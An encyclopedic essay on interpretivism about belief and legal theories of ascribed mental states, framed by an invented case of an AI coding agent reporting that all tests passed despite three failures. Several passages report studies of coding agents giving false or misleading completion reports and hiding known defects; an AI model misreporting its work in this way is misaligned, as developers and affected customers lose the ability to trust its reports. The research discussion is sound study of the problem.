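# Interpretivism about belief, and whether a tribunal's finding can make it true that an AI system knew

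## Whether belief is found or made by interpretation

Interpretivism is the view in the philosophy of mind that someone believes something when the best overall interpretation of them includes that belief, and that no further fact inside the head could show the interpretation to be wrong. It grew out of work that the American philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett published from the 1970s on. Its main rival is representationalism, the view that a belief is an inner state with a certain content and a certain role. Philosophers developed both views with humans in mind, but the choice between them now also bears on AI systems, because people rely on what these systems report and may want to know whether a system knew that a report was false.

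In an invented case, a company uses an AI coding system to change its payment software. The system makes the changes, runs the tests and receives a log that lists three failures. It then tells the developers that all tests passed. They release the software, a customer loses money, and a tribunal has to decide whether the system knew that three tests had failed.

Coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own, sometimes file reports like this. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, includes one in which a developer asked an agent to re-check a task item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature worked. The developer's next message was a database error about a missing column. The analysts classed this as inaccurate self-reporting and recorded its cause as "Cannot Determine". A run in *DecepEval*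 (2026), a benchmark for deception in AI agents, is less clear. The agent reported "All tests passing", which was true of the tests it could see, but it had already identified a defect and left the file unchanged.

Such reports seem to be rare on small jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested fourteen configurations of coding agents on small repositories, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs, most configurations never took the shortcut and then claimed the job was done. The rare cases still matter because developers who hand off a long task often read little besides the report, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

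A mismatch between report and log is not enough to establish what the agent knew. The agent may have registered the failures and concealed them, or it may have written "all tests passed" because reports of this kind usually end that way, without the log influencing the sentence.

### Two pictures of belief

Belief, like desire and intention, is a propositional attitude, meaning a state whose object can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. Different subjects can have different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, the developers may hope that the tests passed, the customer may doubt it, and the system may believe it.

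A tribunal might look for such a state in the system's dispositions or in its inner states. A disposition is what a subject would do in given circumstances, whether or not they arise. Salt in a dry cupboard is disposed to dissolve in water. If the system would have answered "three" to a developer who asked how many tests failed, it had that disposition even though nobody asked. An inner state is a state of the mechanism that produces the behaviour, such as brain activity or a neural network's activations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, places the attitudes that are active at a given moment in a network's activations, and the standing ones in its weights, the numbers that training sets. A test result from ten minutes ago does not fit neatly into either category. Training ended before the tests ran, so the weights cannot contain the result,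 and the system may depend on the text of the session to carry it from one step to the next.

Representationalists say that a subject believes something when it has an inner representation with that content and the representation plays the right role. The representation must be available for drawing conclusions and for working out how to get what the subject wants. The role matters, according to Chalmers, because the same proposition can figure in a belief, a goal or a supposition. A network might represent "three tests failed" only while working out what it would have to write if that were so. For a representationalist, then, the finding "it knew" is true only if the system had an inner state of the right kind when it wrote its report, and the log and the transcript are evidence about that state. According to the encyclopedia, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this view.

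Interpretivists hold that to believe is to be "aptly interpretable as believing", in the words of Devin Sanchez Curry, who defends the view. Dennett's version is based on prediction. Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on food. These actions fall into a pattern once an observer attributes to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, having the belief is nothing more than fitting such a pattern. Davidson arrived at a related view by imagining an interpreter who has to make sense of a stranger's speech and conduct from scratch.

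On this view, the tribunal's finding depends on everything the system did and would have done. Suppose that after the test run it went back to the three faulty functions, added a workaround near each, and would have answered "three" if asked how many tests failed. Unless it believed that three tests had failed, these facts are coincidences. Suppose instead that it kept building on the faulty functions as if they worked, and would have repeated under questioning that everything passed. Then the best interpretation probably does not include that belief, in which case the system did not know, even though its log recorded the failures.

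Interpretivism gets part of its appeal from cases like one in the encyclopedia entry, in which an alien, Rudolfo, steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, though nobody has any idea what is going on in his head. A representationalist can agree and explain why we are so confident, since behaviour that rich is excellent evidence of representations inside. Byrne, in *Interpretivism* (1998), mentions a case that appears to count against interpretivism, a hollow shell that behaves just like a person while someone controls it from Mars. Many would deny that the shell believes anything. Byrne finds that verdict debatable, but he notes that an interpretivist can allow for it by letting the interpreter know about such things. So interpretivism does not by itself forbid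 a tribunal to look inside the system, though Dennett and Davidson, as Byrne reads them, think the interpreter doesn't need to.

In many versions of the case the two views agree. Suppose investigators found activations that track the failed tests but that nothing later in the network uses. A representationalist would say the activations lack the role a belief requires, and an interpretivist would say they make no difference to what the system does or would do, so neither would call them a belief. The views disagree if the system's conduct fits the belief in every respect but no inner state has that content. An interpretivist would then say that the system had the belief, and a representationalist would deny it. They can also disagree about an erratic system whose conduct fits several interpretations equally well. Dennett and Davidson both accept that in some such cases there is no fact of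 the matter, which philosophers call indeterminacy. A representationalist could still look for an answer in the mechanism.

A tribunal has no settled theory of belief to rely on. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on getting AI systems to report what they know, notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents is controversial.

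### Four meanings of "constitutive"

Interpretivists often say that interpretation is constitutive of belief. A constitutive attribution makes it true that the subject has the state, rather than reporting that it does. But people use "constitutive" for at least four different claims, and the one most interpretivists care about does not imply that a tribunal could make it true that the coding system knew by finding that it did.

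That claim concerns an ideal interpreter, an imaginary figure with all the permitted evidence who makes no errors of reasoning. In Byrne's formulation, a subject believes that p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter, if there were one, would tend to attribute that belief to the subject. The equivalence must hold because of the concept of belief rather than by coincidence. It must also be informative, so we can't define the ideal interpreter as whoever gets the answer right. Philosophers call a concept that works like this judgement-dependent.

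Belief is often compared to colour, and *How Beliefs are like Colors* (Curry 2021) builds an account of belief on the comparison. Suppose that being navy consists in looking navy to people with normal eyesight in daylight. A customer who takes a navy jacket for black under the shop's lamps is still mistaken. Likewise, if an ideal interpreter would not attribute a belief to an AI system, a tribunal's finding that the system had it is false, however carefully the tribunal worked.

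Byrne also raises a caution about the word "constitutive". An "if and only if" runs in both directions, so strictly the formula matches the interpreter's verdicts to the facts about belief without implying that the verdicts are more basic or that they produce the facts. Mölder, in *Belief*, a recent defence of interpretivism, makes the stronger claim that having a belief consists in its being correctly ascribable, though he calls this a lightweight form of constitution. The disagreement changes little for the tribunal, because on either account its finding has to meet a standard that it did not set.

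A much bolder claim is that an actual judge's verdict fixes the fact, much as a coat is in fashion because enough people treat it as in fashion. Had everybody ignored the coat, it would not have been fashionable, and they would not have overlooked anything. If belief were like that, the system would have known because the tribunal said so. Two tribunals with the same log could reach opposite findings and neither would be mistaken. An appeal court that found the evidence too thin would have no error about the system's mind to correct. Mölder defends the constitutive role of interpretation but rejects this version of it. He says the bare act of ascribing a belief "could be whimsical" and disregard the evidence, so the subject's actions and circumstances have to contribute too. It is hard to see how someone who holds the bolder claim could reply without giving up the idea that findings about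 belief can be careless.

Tribunals can create a legal status, and this power is easily mistaken for a power over the facts. Donald Eugene Miller Jr. disappeared in the 1980s. In 1994 a probate court in Hancock County, Ohio, declared him dead after his ex-wife sought the ruling so that she and their children could draw Social Security death benefits. He turned up again around 2005 and later went to court to have the ruling reversed. The Los Angeles Times' *Walking dead invade Ohio — really!* (2013) reports that the judge could see a man in apparent good health, but the law allowed no change to a death ruling after three years, so Miller remained legally dead. The status had real effects on Miller, who wanted his driver's licence and Social Security number back, but it did not affect whether he was alive.

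His case also illustrates finality, which means that nobody can challenge a ruling any longer, whether or not it is correct. Once a ruling that the coding system knew is final, it could decide who pays the customer, even if the system did not know.

Finally, describing people can change them. *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (1975) reports an experiment in which adults repeatedly told one group of fifth graders that they were neat and tidy, and another that they ought to be. A third group heard nothing. The first group changed their behaviour considerably more than the second. A second study found a similar advantage for telling second graders that they had the ability or the motivation to do well in mathematics. In the London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*, the philosopher Ian Hacking calls the general pattern a looping effect. Investigators classify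 people, the classification changes them, and it then no longer quite fits.

Something similar can happen with language models, which learn from text that includes writing about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. Extra documents about aligned AI lowered their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and part of the effect survived later training. So a widely reported finding that a coding system knowingly lied might, through training data, make later systems a little more likely to lie. But it cannot give the original system a belief that it lacked when it wrote its report.

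### Knowing and believing

The tribunal's question is about knowledge, which requires more than belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) starts from a three-part account, on which someone knows that P if P is true, they believe that P, and they are justified in believing it. Most epistemologists think each condition is necessary, but few now think the three together are enough. For example, a traveller might mistake a mirage for water when there happens to be water under a rock at that very spot. Their belief that there is water there is true and arguably justified, but they don't know it.

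Truth is the least controversial of the conditions for knowledge. Even if interpretation fixes what the system believed, it does not fix whether the tests failed, which depends on the software. If all the tests had passed and the log was wrong, the system could have believed on good evidence that three had failed, but no interpretation could have made that belief knowledge. The tribunal therefore has to establish the test results separately, from the log or by running the tests again.

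Some philosophers doubt that knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford described a man, Albert, who thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, and gets many other answers right. Radford held that Albert knows she died in 1603, because he once learned it and has not forgotten it, but does not believe it. Some evidence suggests that many ordinary speakers react to such stories in the same way. Others reply that Albert believes it without realising, or that he is too hesitant to know it. A coding system that would answer "three" when asked, but whose other conduct shows no sign of the failures, looks much like Albert. A tribunal that uses "knew" in its everyday sense might find that the system knew and leave open whether it believed.

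Justification raises a different difficulty. People sometimes use "know" in a thin sense that requires only true belief. When a friend wonders whether Eugene knows about his surprise party, nobody cares how good his evidence is. In the fuller sense, the belief must also be based on good grounds, and merely having those grounds is not enough. Someone might ignore excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then come to believe it because a black cat crossed the street. Similarly, the coding system had the log, but its belief may not have been based on it. One way to investigate this is to rerun the system with altered logs and see whether its answers change with them. An interpretivist might say that basing the belief on the log consists only of a steady match between logs and answers, along with the rest of the system's conduct. A representationalist will ask whether the log produced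 the inner state that the system relied on, and will count the reruns only as evidence of that.

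## Courts and states of mind, 1885 to 2025

Courts decide every day what people knew and intended, without first choosing between interpretivism and representationalism. But lawyers have argued for more than a century about what a court is doing when it makes such a finding. The orthodox answer is that the court discovers a fact that already existed. Others say that the court ascribes the state of mind, and some add that there was never anything to discover.

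### As much a fact as digestion

The best-known statement of the orthodox view comes from *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, an 1885 judgment of the English Court of Appeal. A company's directors had issued a circular asking the public for loans to complete alterations to its buildings, buy horses and vans, and develop the supply of fish. A lender who lost his money sued the directors for deceit. Their lawyers argued that the circular had only stated an intention, and that no one is liable for failing to carry out an intention. Lord Justice Bowen replied that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of ...", so if the directors never had the purpose they announced, they had misstated a fact about themselves.

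Bowen admitted that it is very difficult to prove what someone's state of mind was at a particular time. The evidence in this case was all outward. The directors had attended board meetings where the company's money troubles were discussed. The company owed £5,000 to its bankers, another £5,000 on a second mortgage and large sums to tradesmen, and if it missed the instalments on its main mortgage, the lender could call in the whole £21,500. From this evidence and the directors' own answers under cross-examination, all three judges concluded that the real purpose of the loan was to pay pressing debts.

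Lords Justice Fry and Bowen differed over what the directors knew. Fry found that the statement was false to the directors' knowledge. Bowen would not say "knowingly", and found only that their recklessness was great enough for the law to treat it as fraud. This did not affect the result, because recklessness is enough for deceit. The disagreement was still substantive, because Bowen was too cautious if the directors knew, and Fry was wrong if they didn't.

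The judges also had to decide whether the circular had influenced the lender, who admitted that he would not have lent the money without his mistaken belief that the company's property secured the loan. Bowen reasoned that the first thing a man asks before he lends money is what it is wanted for, and that the lender would be "unlike the rest of his race" if the answer had not influenced him. An interpretivist would recognise this method of attributing the beliefs and motives that make the best sense of what someone did. The decision did not depend on any view about inner states, although the comparison with digestion may sound representationalist because digestion goes on inside the body. Interpretivists also think it is a fact whether somebody believes something. Bowen's remark is incompatible only with the idea that a court's finding about the directors' minds could not be mistaken.

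### Kelsen on facts inside the law

The Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen appears to say the opposite. He argued in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), and again in the second edition of his *Pure Theory of Law* (1960), that a court in a sense creates the facts on which it rules.

Kelsen's argument starts from an ordinary legal rule, such as "whoever steals shall go to prison". He thought this was incomplete. People disagree about who stole what, so a legal order has to appoint somebody to settle the matter and lay down a procedure. The full rule is that if the competent court has established by the prescribed procedure that someone stole, that person shall go to prison. The opinions of the neighbours or the accused have no such effect. A theft therefore enters the law only when the court establishes it. Kelsen concluded that the world of law contains no facts "in themselves",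 and he called the court's finding constitutive. He compared the law to King Midas, whose touch turned everything to gold, because everything the law refers to acquires a legal existence.

Kelsen used "constitutive" in the sense, set out earlier, that concerns legal status. He accepted that a final judgment may convict someone who did nothing, and he did not think a verdict could make it true that a man stole a horse last March. His point was that once the judgment is final, whether the man did it no longer matters in law. The Ohio ruling that Donald Miller was dead is an example.

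Kelsen's argument also applies to every other kind of fact. A court that hears a farmer's insurance claim may have to establish how much rain fell in June, and in Kelsen's sense the court creates that rainfall too. So his argument cannot show that minds are a special case, and it leaves open whether the coding system knew of the failed tests.

The completed rule also can't guide a judge who is still deciding whether to convict. A prison governor can apply it by checking whether a court has convicted the man at the gate, but the judge can't settle whether he stole by checking whether she has already found that he did. She needs an instruction to find that he stole only if he did steal, and that instruction refers to the theft itself. Kelsen's theory has room for such instructions, because general rules can govern what courts decide. But he also held that the law authorises a court of last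 resort to decide differently, since its judgment is valid either way. This explains why a wrong judgment binds people, but not what the judge was trying to get right.

### Ascribing instead of describing

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a more radical proposal than Kelsen's, about what a finding means rather than what effect it has. In his 1949 essay *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights*, he held that sentences of the form "he did it" are not primarily descriptive. *Geach and Ascriptivism* (Duarte d'Almeida 2016) summarises the thesis as the claim that such sentences ascribe responsibility for actions. Hart compared them with "this is yours", which he thought people can say without describing the thing. A man who says it as he hands over his watch is giving the watch away, and a judge who says it at the end of a property dispute is deciding who gets the property.

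Hart supported the thesis with a feature of legal concepts that he called defeasibility. If one person makes an offer and another accepts it, there is normally a contract, unless there was fraud or duress, or one of them was insane. Hart doubted that any definition could replace the word "unless" with a complete set of conditions. He applied the same idea to states of mind. Lawyers say that a contract requires true and free consent, or that a crime requires a guilty mind. Hart thought that such phrases were a short way of saying that no recognised defence applied, such as mistake, accident or coercion, rather than a demand for some inner ingredient. If he was right, a tribunal could treat a false report as a knowing one unless someone produced an excuse, for instance that the log had been unreadable, and it would not have to look for any further state called knowledge.

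Geach (1960), in *Ascriptivism*, produced the objection that made the essay famous. He agreed with part of the motivation. Philosophers had often said that an act is voluntary if an inner act of will sets it off, and he thought that every attempt to identify such inner acts would run into insuperable difficulties. But he denied that words like "voluntary" therefore only ascribe. His reason was that these words also occur in sentences that ascribe nothing to anybody. Suppose that a lawyer argues as follows:

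1. If the directors knew that the circular was false, they committed fraud.
2. The directors knew that the circular was false.
3. So the directors committed fraud.

Someone who asserts only the first line has not accused the directors of anything, and may even think they were honest. So the meaning of "knew" in that line cannot consist in holding them responsible. The word must have the same meaning in the second line for the argument to be valid. Its meaning there therefore cannot consist in ascribing responsibility either, even if the speaker is using the word to do that.

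An ascriptivist could borrow Kelsen's device and read the first line as "if the court finds that the directors knew". That sentence is fine, but the court cannot use it to decide whether to make the finding, so the earlier difficulty remains.

Hart gave in to his critics and left this essay out of *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), his collection of essays on criminal responsibility. He explained in the preface that he no longer thought its main claims defensible. Some later writers think he gave in too easily. Duarte d'Almeida argues that Geach's objection was beside the point and that Hart was wrong to disown the essay in response. Ogleznev's *The Frege–Geach Problem, Modus Ponens, and Legal Language* (2018) offers a solution to the Frege–Geach problem based on a model of ascriptive legal language, and *Meaning and Deeds* tries to revive ascriptivism.

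Because Hart says "primarily", he could reply that "the directors knew" has a descriptive content that stays the same inside and outside "if" clauses, but that a judge who says it in a judgment is mainly holding the directors to account. This seems right about judgments, and the objection does not refute it. But it concedes that the sentence has a content, which was already true or false before the judge spoke. Interpretivists can accept this, because their theory is about what makes "she knew" true, and a sentence that can be true can also go into an "if" clause.

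### Rulings that are final and wrong

Hart returned to the authority of courts in *The Concept of Law* (1961), this time to answer people who say that the law is simply whatever the courts say it is. He asked readers to imagine a game whose players keep the score themselves, mostly agreeing but sometimes quarrelling. They then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. A player can still shout that the ball crossed the line, but this no longer has any official effect.

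Hart thought that the score is whatever the scorer says it is only in the sense that nobody can overturn the scorer's ruling. The scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer has a duty to apply it as well as possible. A player who complains that the scorer missed a goal may therefore be right, although the complaint does not change the official score. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses to apply. In that game the scorer could not make a mistake, so there would be no point in arguing about whether the ball crossed the line.

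Judges already relied on the same distinction in 1885. In the Court of Appeal, Fry said he would not like to differ from the trial judge about what had influenced the lender, even if he were not convinced himself, because the trial judge had heard the man give evidence. He was prepared to let a finding stand without being sure it was right. If the finding had made it true that the circular influenced the lender, Fry would have had no reason to doubt that it did.

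Hart accepted that judges sometimes make law, because legislators cannot foresee every case and general words have borderline uses. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, points out that Hart accepts discretion at the margins of rules and claims only that it falls short of scorer's discretion. Shiner also describes a distinction drawn by Hart's critic Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher. An official may have discretion in the sense that nobody can review the decision, or in the sense that no standard set by the relevant authority binds it. Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. Even if nobody can reverse the sergeant's choice, he chooses wrongly if he takes a new recruit and leaves a veteran behind. If the lieutenant had told him to take any five men he liked, the same choice would not have violated the order.

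A tribunal that has to decide whether an AI system knew something has received an order of the first kind. If it is unclear how "knew" applies to such a system, the tribunal may have to decide what the word covers, which is lawmaking. Even if it rules that a system "knows" whatever its later conduct reliably takes into account, it must still find out whether this system's conduct took the failed tests into account, and it can get that wrong.

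Hart's example also suggests how the legal meaning of "knew" might change. He thought players could tolerate occasional bad rulings and still be playing the same game, but that they would be playing a different one if the scorer regularly ignored the rule and they accepted those rulings. Similarly, if tribunals found for years that a system knew whatever its log contained, and everyone accepted this, "knew" would acquire a new sense in that area of law. Those systems would have known in the new sense, but whether any of them believed what was in their logs would remain an open question.

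### Intent and the Berlin street race

The idea that courts ascribe mental states is still current in criminal law, particularly in Germany. Abraham and Bung (2025), in *Zur Zukunft subjektiver Zurechnung*, a volume on the future of attributing subjective guilt, note an oddity of criminal trials. The central question is what the accused knew and wanted, but the most promising source, the accused, does not have to say anything. Even when defendants talk, prosecutors and judges tend to be wary of mental criteria because these are hard to pin down and easy to manipulate.

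Most of the dispute concerns the weakest form of intent, which German lawyers call *dolus eventualis*. The offender sees that someone may die and accepts it, without aiming at a death. An offender who sees the same danger but seriously trusts that nobody will die is guilty only of negligence. Two drivers could take the same route at the same speed, and one could get a life sentence for murder while the other faced at most five years.

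The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, had to apply this distinction to a street race in its judgment of 1 March 2018 (4 StR 399/17). Two men had raced through the centre of Berlin at night in February 2016, ignoring red lights. At a junction one of them, driving at 160 km/h or more, hit a car that was crossing on green, killing its driver. The Berlin Regional Court convicted both men of murder. It found that they had accepted the possibility of a death by the time they drove into the junction. The Federal Court quashed the convictions. On the trial court's own findings, the men could no longer have avoided the crash at that point, so the intent came too late to guide anything that caused the death. The Federal Court also saw no basis for the trial court's assumption that drivers like these feel too safe in their cars to be deterred by the risk to themselves.

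This reasoning treats intent as forming at a particular moment. It is hard to see how intent could form a second too late if it were only a label that the judge attaches afterwards. But nobody had direct evidence of what the drivers were thinking in that second. At a retrial in 2019, the Regional Court found that the intent had formed earlier, when the men could still have braked, and convicted both of murder again. The Federal Court later upheld the conviction of the driver who had hit the car and overturned the other man's. A sceptic might ask whether these courts were dating a mental event or deciding how much blame each driver deserved.

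The German legal philosopher Joachim Hruschka argued in the 1980s that courts find intent so hard to prove because they mistakenly treat it as a fact that evidence could reveal. In his view, courts establish other facts, about the circumstances and the offender's conduct, and ascribe intent based on those.

Jakobs (2020), in *Kritik des Vorsatzbegriffs*, arrives at a similar position by asking what intent is for. He wants to develop it as a legal concept rather than a name for psychological facts. He observes that an act may seem a mere thrill to the person doing it but count in society as killing, and the law has to decide which view matters. He traces the choice to two thinkers of around 1800. The jurist Feuerbach treated offenders as individuals whom the law steers by working on their desires, so their actual psychology was what counted. Hegel asked what the conduct of a thinking being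 means in society. Jakobs sides with Hegel, and complains that today's lawyers prefer the psychological approach because it is easier to picture.

Abraham and Bung describe a resulting correction, under which a person's hope that all will end well is "communicatively irrelevant" if it conflicts with what he knows to be the general assessment of his conduct. A racer who knows how everyone regards driving through red lights at 160 km/h could not then escape a finding of intent by showing that he sincerely believed in his luck. Jakobs even allows that ignorance can sometimes weigh as much as intent.

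This makes intent much less private, but a judge's finding still doesn't make it true that the driver had it, because the judge can be wrong about how people generally regard a manoeuvre and about whether the driver knew. Readers of the judgment also now learn less about the driver from a finding of "intent", and would have to look elsewhere to find out what he expected to happen at the junction. If a tribunal used "knew" in a similar way about a coding system, it could find that the system knew because anyone in its position ought to have noticed the failures. That might be a sensible basis for liability, but it would be misleading to report the finding as a discovery about what the system believed.

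### Indicators and definitions

Puppe (2006) criticises a different way of avoiding the question of what intent is in *Begriffskonzeptionen des dolus eventualis*. German lawyers had proposed one formula after another for the element of will in *dolus eventualis*, such as that the offender "approves" the result, "puts up with" it or "makes it his own". Some of them grew tired of this and turned to indicators, which are outward signs, such as a deadly weapon or careful preparation, from which a court may infer intent. Winfried Hassemer went further and held that the indicators are part of the concept of intent, because it can't be applied without them.

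Defining a concept by a test is legitimate in principle. For example, we can define one material as harder than another if a point made of the first will scratch a surface made of the second. But this test gives an answer for any two materials, and nobody has a comparable test for intent. The published lists of indicators are only examples, and they come with no rule for weighing one indicator against another. Defining a concept by a test can also lose information. Chemists discovered by experiment that a test called Fehling's reaction detects fructose. If "fructose" meant "whatever gives that reaction", this would be true by definition instead of a discovery.

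Lothar Philipps tried to supply the missing method. He arranged the indicators in a decision tree, rated how far each was present in the case, for instance from 0 to 1, and had a computer program combine the ratings. The judge was then to compare the result with his own sense of justice and, if they clashed, change the ratings until the result matched it. Puppe asks what the calculation contributes if the judge's feeling decides the result. Her objection applies equally to replacing the question whether an AI system knew with a scorecard of its behaviour, because someone must still say what the score measures.

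She gives an example of what happens otherwise. A trained karate fighter struck a crying fifteen-month-old child on the head with the edge of his hand, and the child died. In one work, the criminal lawyer Claus Roxin stressed that the man was an affectionate father who had tried to revive the child, and concluded that the man had no intent to kill. In his textbook, Roxin stressed that the man had badly abused the child earlier that evening and knew how deadly such blows are, and concluded that the man did have that intent. Nothing in the indicators themselves determined which ones should count for more.

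Puppe proposes a definition based on knowledge. It depends on whether the offender recognised a danger so serious that a reasonable person would run it only if they accepted the result. Whether he took the danger seriously himself is irrelevant. She borrows a case in which a poor marksman bets that he can shoot a glass ball out of a fairground attendant's hand. He desperately wants to miss the hand, because hitting it would lose him the bet, but no court would acquit him of intentionally injuring her if he hit it. By contrast, a driver who sounds his horn and heads for a police officer in the road may reasonably trust the officer to jump aside, so he endangers the officer without intending to kill. On this test, the Berlin case would depend on what danger the racers recognised and whether anyone could reasonably have relied on crossing traffic to get out of the way.

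She accepts some ascription. She reports that both sides of the German debate now agree that "he decided in favour of the result" is an interpretation of the offender's conduct and not an observable finding. They disagree about which facts the interpretation may use. Her side restricts it to the act and the danger the offender had in mind, while the other side also allows his character and his behaviour before and after the act. But she also says that courts can and do establish inner facts, and she bases her interpretation on one of them, the offender's awareness of danger. A tribunal should therefore be careful about borrowing from this debate. The mental states that German lawyers describe as ascribed are mostly wanting or accepting a result. The question about the coding system is whether it knew, and in her theory knowledge is one of the facts on which the court bases its interpretation.

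### Mental and normative at once

de Jong (2011), in *Theorizing criminal intent*, rejects the choice between a psychological and a normative concept. He calls intent "an essentially psychic or mental and therefore normative phenomenon". The surprising word is "therefore". On his account intent is not a thing located in the offender's mind, or in the action. It is a relation between a person and the social world, in which the person gives an action a direction and the action makes that direction visible to others. People can read it only because they share rules under which a piece of conduct counts as having a certain meaning. The norms come in because there is no other way of understanding what someone intends.

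In practice the court starts from the outward features of the act and its setting, and reconstructs the intention a reasonable person could have had in acting that way in those circumstances. The theory could go wrong here, because a reasonable person who drove at a junction at that speed might have had to accept that someone could die, but the actual driver may have been unreasonable. De Jong describes the aim as reconstructing the inner world behind the outward signs, so presumably evidence about the individual can correct the court's reconstruction. Otherwise his view would be hard to distinguish from Jakobs's.

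Of all these legal theories, this one comes closest to interpretivism. But his norms include the purposes of criminal law, especially holding people responsible, and it isn't obvious that those purposes should influence what we say someone intended. People's moral judgements do appear to influence it. In a 2003 experiment, the American philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme, knowing but not caring that it will harm the environment. About four in five said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and he cared just as little, fewer than one in four said that he helped it intentionally. In the volume edited by Abraham and Bung, Christoph Bublitz argues that criminal lawyers should study the psychology of people who ascribe intentions, because this effect suggests a distortion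 in their intuitions. Others might reply that the ordinary concept of intention is partly moral, in which case nobody has made a mistake. But the charge of distortion makes sense only if the person had an intention, independent of the ascription, that the ascription could misrepresent.

In the same volume, Luís Greco asks in the title of his chapter whether intent is in the offender's head or the judge's. According to Abraham and Bung, he is responding to the recurrent claim that courts cannot find intent, and that it first comes into being when they deal with the event and ascribe it. He rejects this claim on every possible interpretation as false, obscure, or both. If "ascribed" means only that judges infer intent from outward signs and that the law defines what counts as intent, the claim is a confusing way to state a truth that Bowen could have accepted. If it means that the verdict produces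 the intent, the claim is false, because it implies that the Berlin drivers had no intent until a court convicted them more than a year after the crash.

An interpretivist could agree with Greco that the judge does not produce the intent but still hesitate over his question, because interpretivists think an intention belongs to the pattern of a person's conduct and doesn't have to be in anyone's head.

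## Radical interpretation and the principle of charity, 1960 to 1974

An interpreter judging what someone believed from their conduct usually relies on a great deal she already knows. The judges in *Edgington* understood the directors' circular because they spoke English and knew roughly what lenders care about. But if belief is whatever the best interpretation attributes, interpretivists have to explain how anyone could reach that interpretation without assuming beliefs from the start. Radical interpretation means working out what someone believes, wants and means from evidence that presupposes none of these. Davidson named the project in 1973, having adapted it from a thought experiment by his mentor, the American philosopher W. V. Quine.

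### Quine's linguist

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language she does not know at all. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess. Once she has worked out his words for yes and no, she can test the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. He says yes when there is another rabbit and no when there is an owl.

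Quine allowed a linguist translating an unknown language no evidence except the speaker's dispositions to accept or reject sentences. He held that linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what people could gather from observable behaviour.

Whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit. A second linguist who translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" will therefore expect exactly the same answers as the first. They can't settle the matter by pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the man says yes, he seems to be talking about the whole rabbit, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But the linguists first have to translate his expression for "is the same as", and the second linguist can translate it as "is part of the same rabbit as" and so expect a yes too.

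Each manual works on its own, but *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* points out that people cannot alternate between them. Someone who took "gavagai" from the second manual and "is the same as" from the first would expect the man to say no. Philosophers such as Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor have looked for better tests, and Quine's defenders have replied that a linguist can always save a strange translation by making another translation stranger. Dolan (1967) summed up Quine's doctrine as the view that empirical constraints on translation manuals exist but are slack.

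The rabbit translations differ over what a word refers to but agree about when the whole sentence is true. Quine's second argument concerns whole sentences. When an observation conflicts with a scientific theory, scientists can choose which part of the theory to change, so different theories can fit the same observations. Suppose theories A and B fit all possible observations but differ about things nobody can observe. Two linguists who accept A translate a foreign physicist. One attributes A to her, and the other attributes B, although he finds B too odd to believe. Both translations fit her reports of observations equally well, and Quine concluded that there is no fact about which theory she holds.

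Noam Chomsky objected that every science has this problem. Evidence never singles out one theory of trees, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that once we accept a theory of nature, it settles the facts about trees but still leaves both translations of the physicist open. He assumed that the only physical facts relevant to translation are facts about what people would accept or reject. A representationalist will also consider what happens in the physicist's brain when she uses her theory, and Quine's argument gives no independent reason to ignore that.

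The thesis that translation is indeterminate affects belief because we usually say what people believe by translating sentences they accept. In *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, Darmstadter noted that the thesis has awkward consequences for common-sense notions of belief. If a woman sincerely accepts a sentence, and two equally good translations of it differ in truth value, it is unclear whether she has a true belief or a false one.

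Quine thought that translation was still possible in practice. The linguist will choose "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier, and because she assumes that the speaker sees the world roughly as she does. If her manual translates his remarks as one silly thing after another, the manual is more likely to be wrong than he is to be silly. Quine took the name "the principle of charity" from Neil Wilson, who had used it for a similar maxim in 1959.

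### Davidson's procedure

A translation manual matches sentences with sentences, so someone could know that "Schnee ist weiss" translates "La neige est blanche" without understanding either. Davidson wanted a theory that connects a speaker's sentences with the world by stating the conditions under which each is true. Because speakers can understand indefinitely many sentences, the theory has to derive these conditions from rules about a limited stock of words. For German, the rules might include that "Schnee" refers to snow and that "ist weiss" is true of white things, which together imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

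"Schnee ist weiss" is also true if and only if grass is green, since snow is white and grass is green. But this statement doesn't give the meaning of the German sentence. Davidson answered that an interpreter should test the whole theory, including what it implies about other sentences. If "Schnee" referred to grass, it would be hard to explain why Germans point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee".

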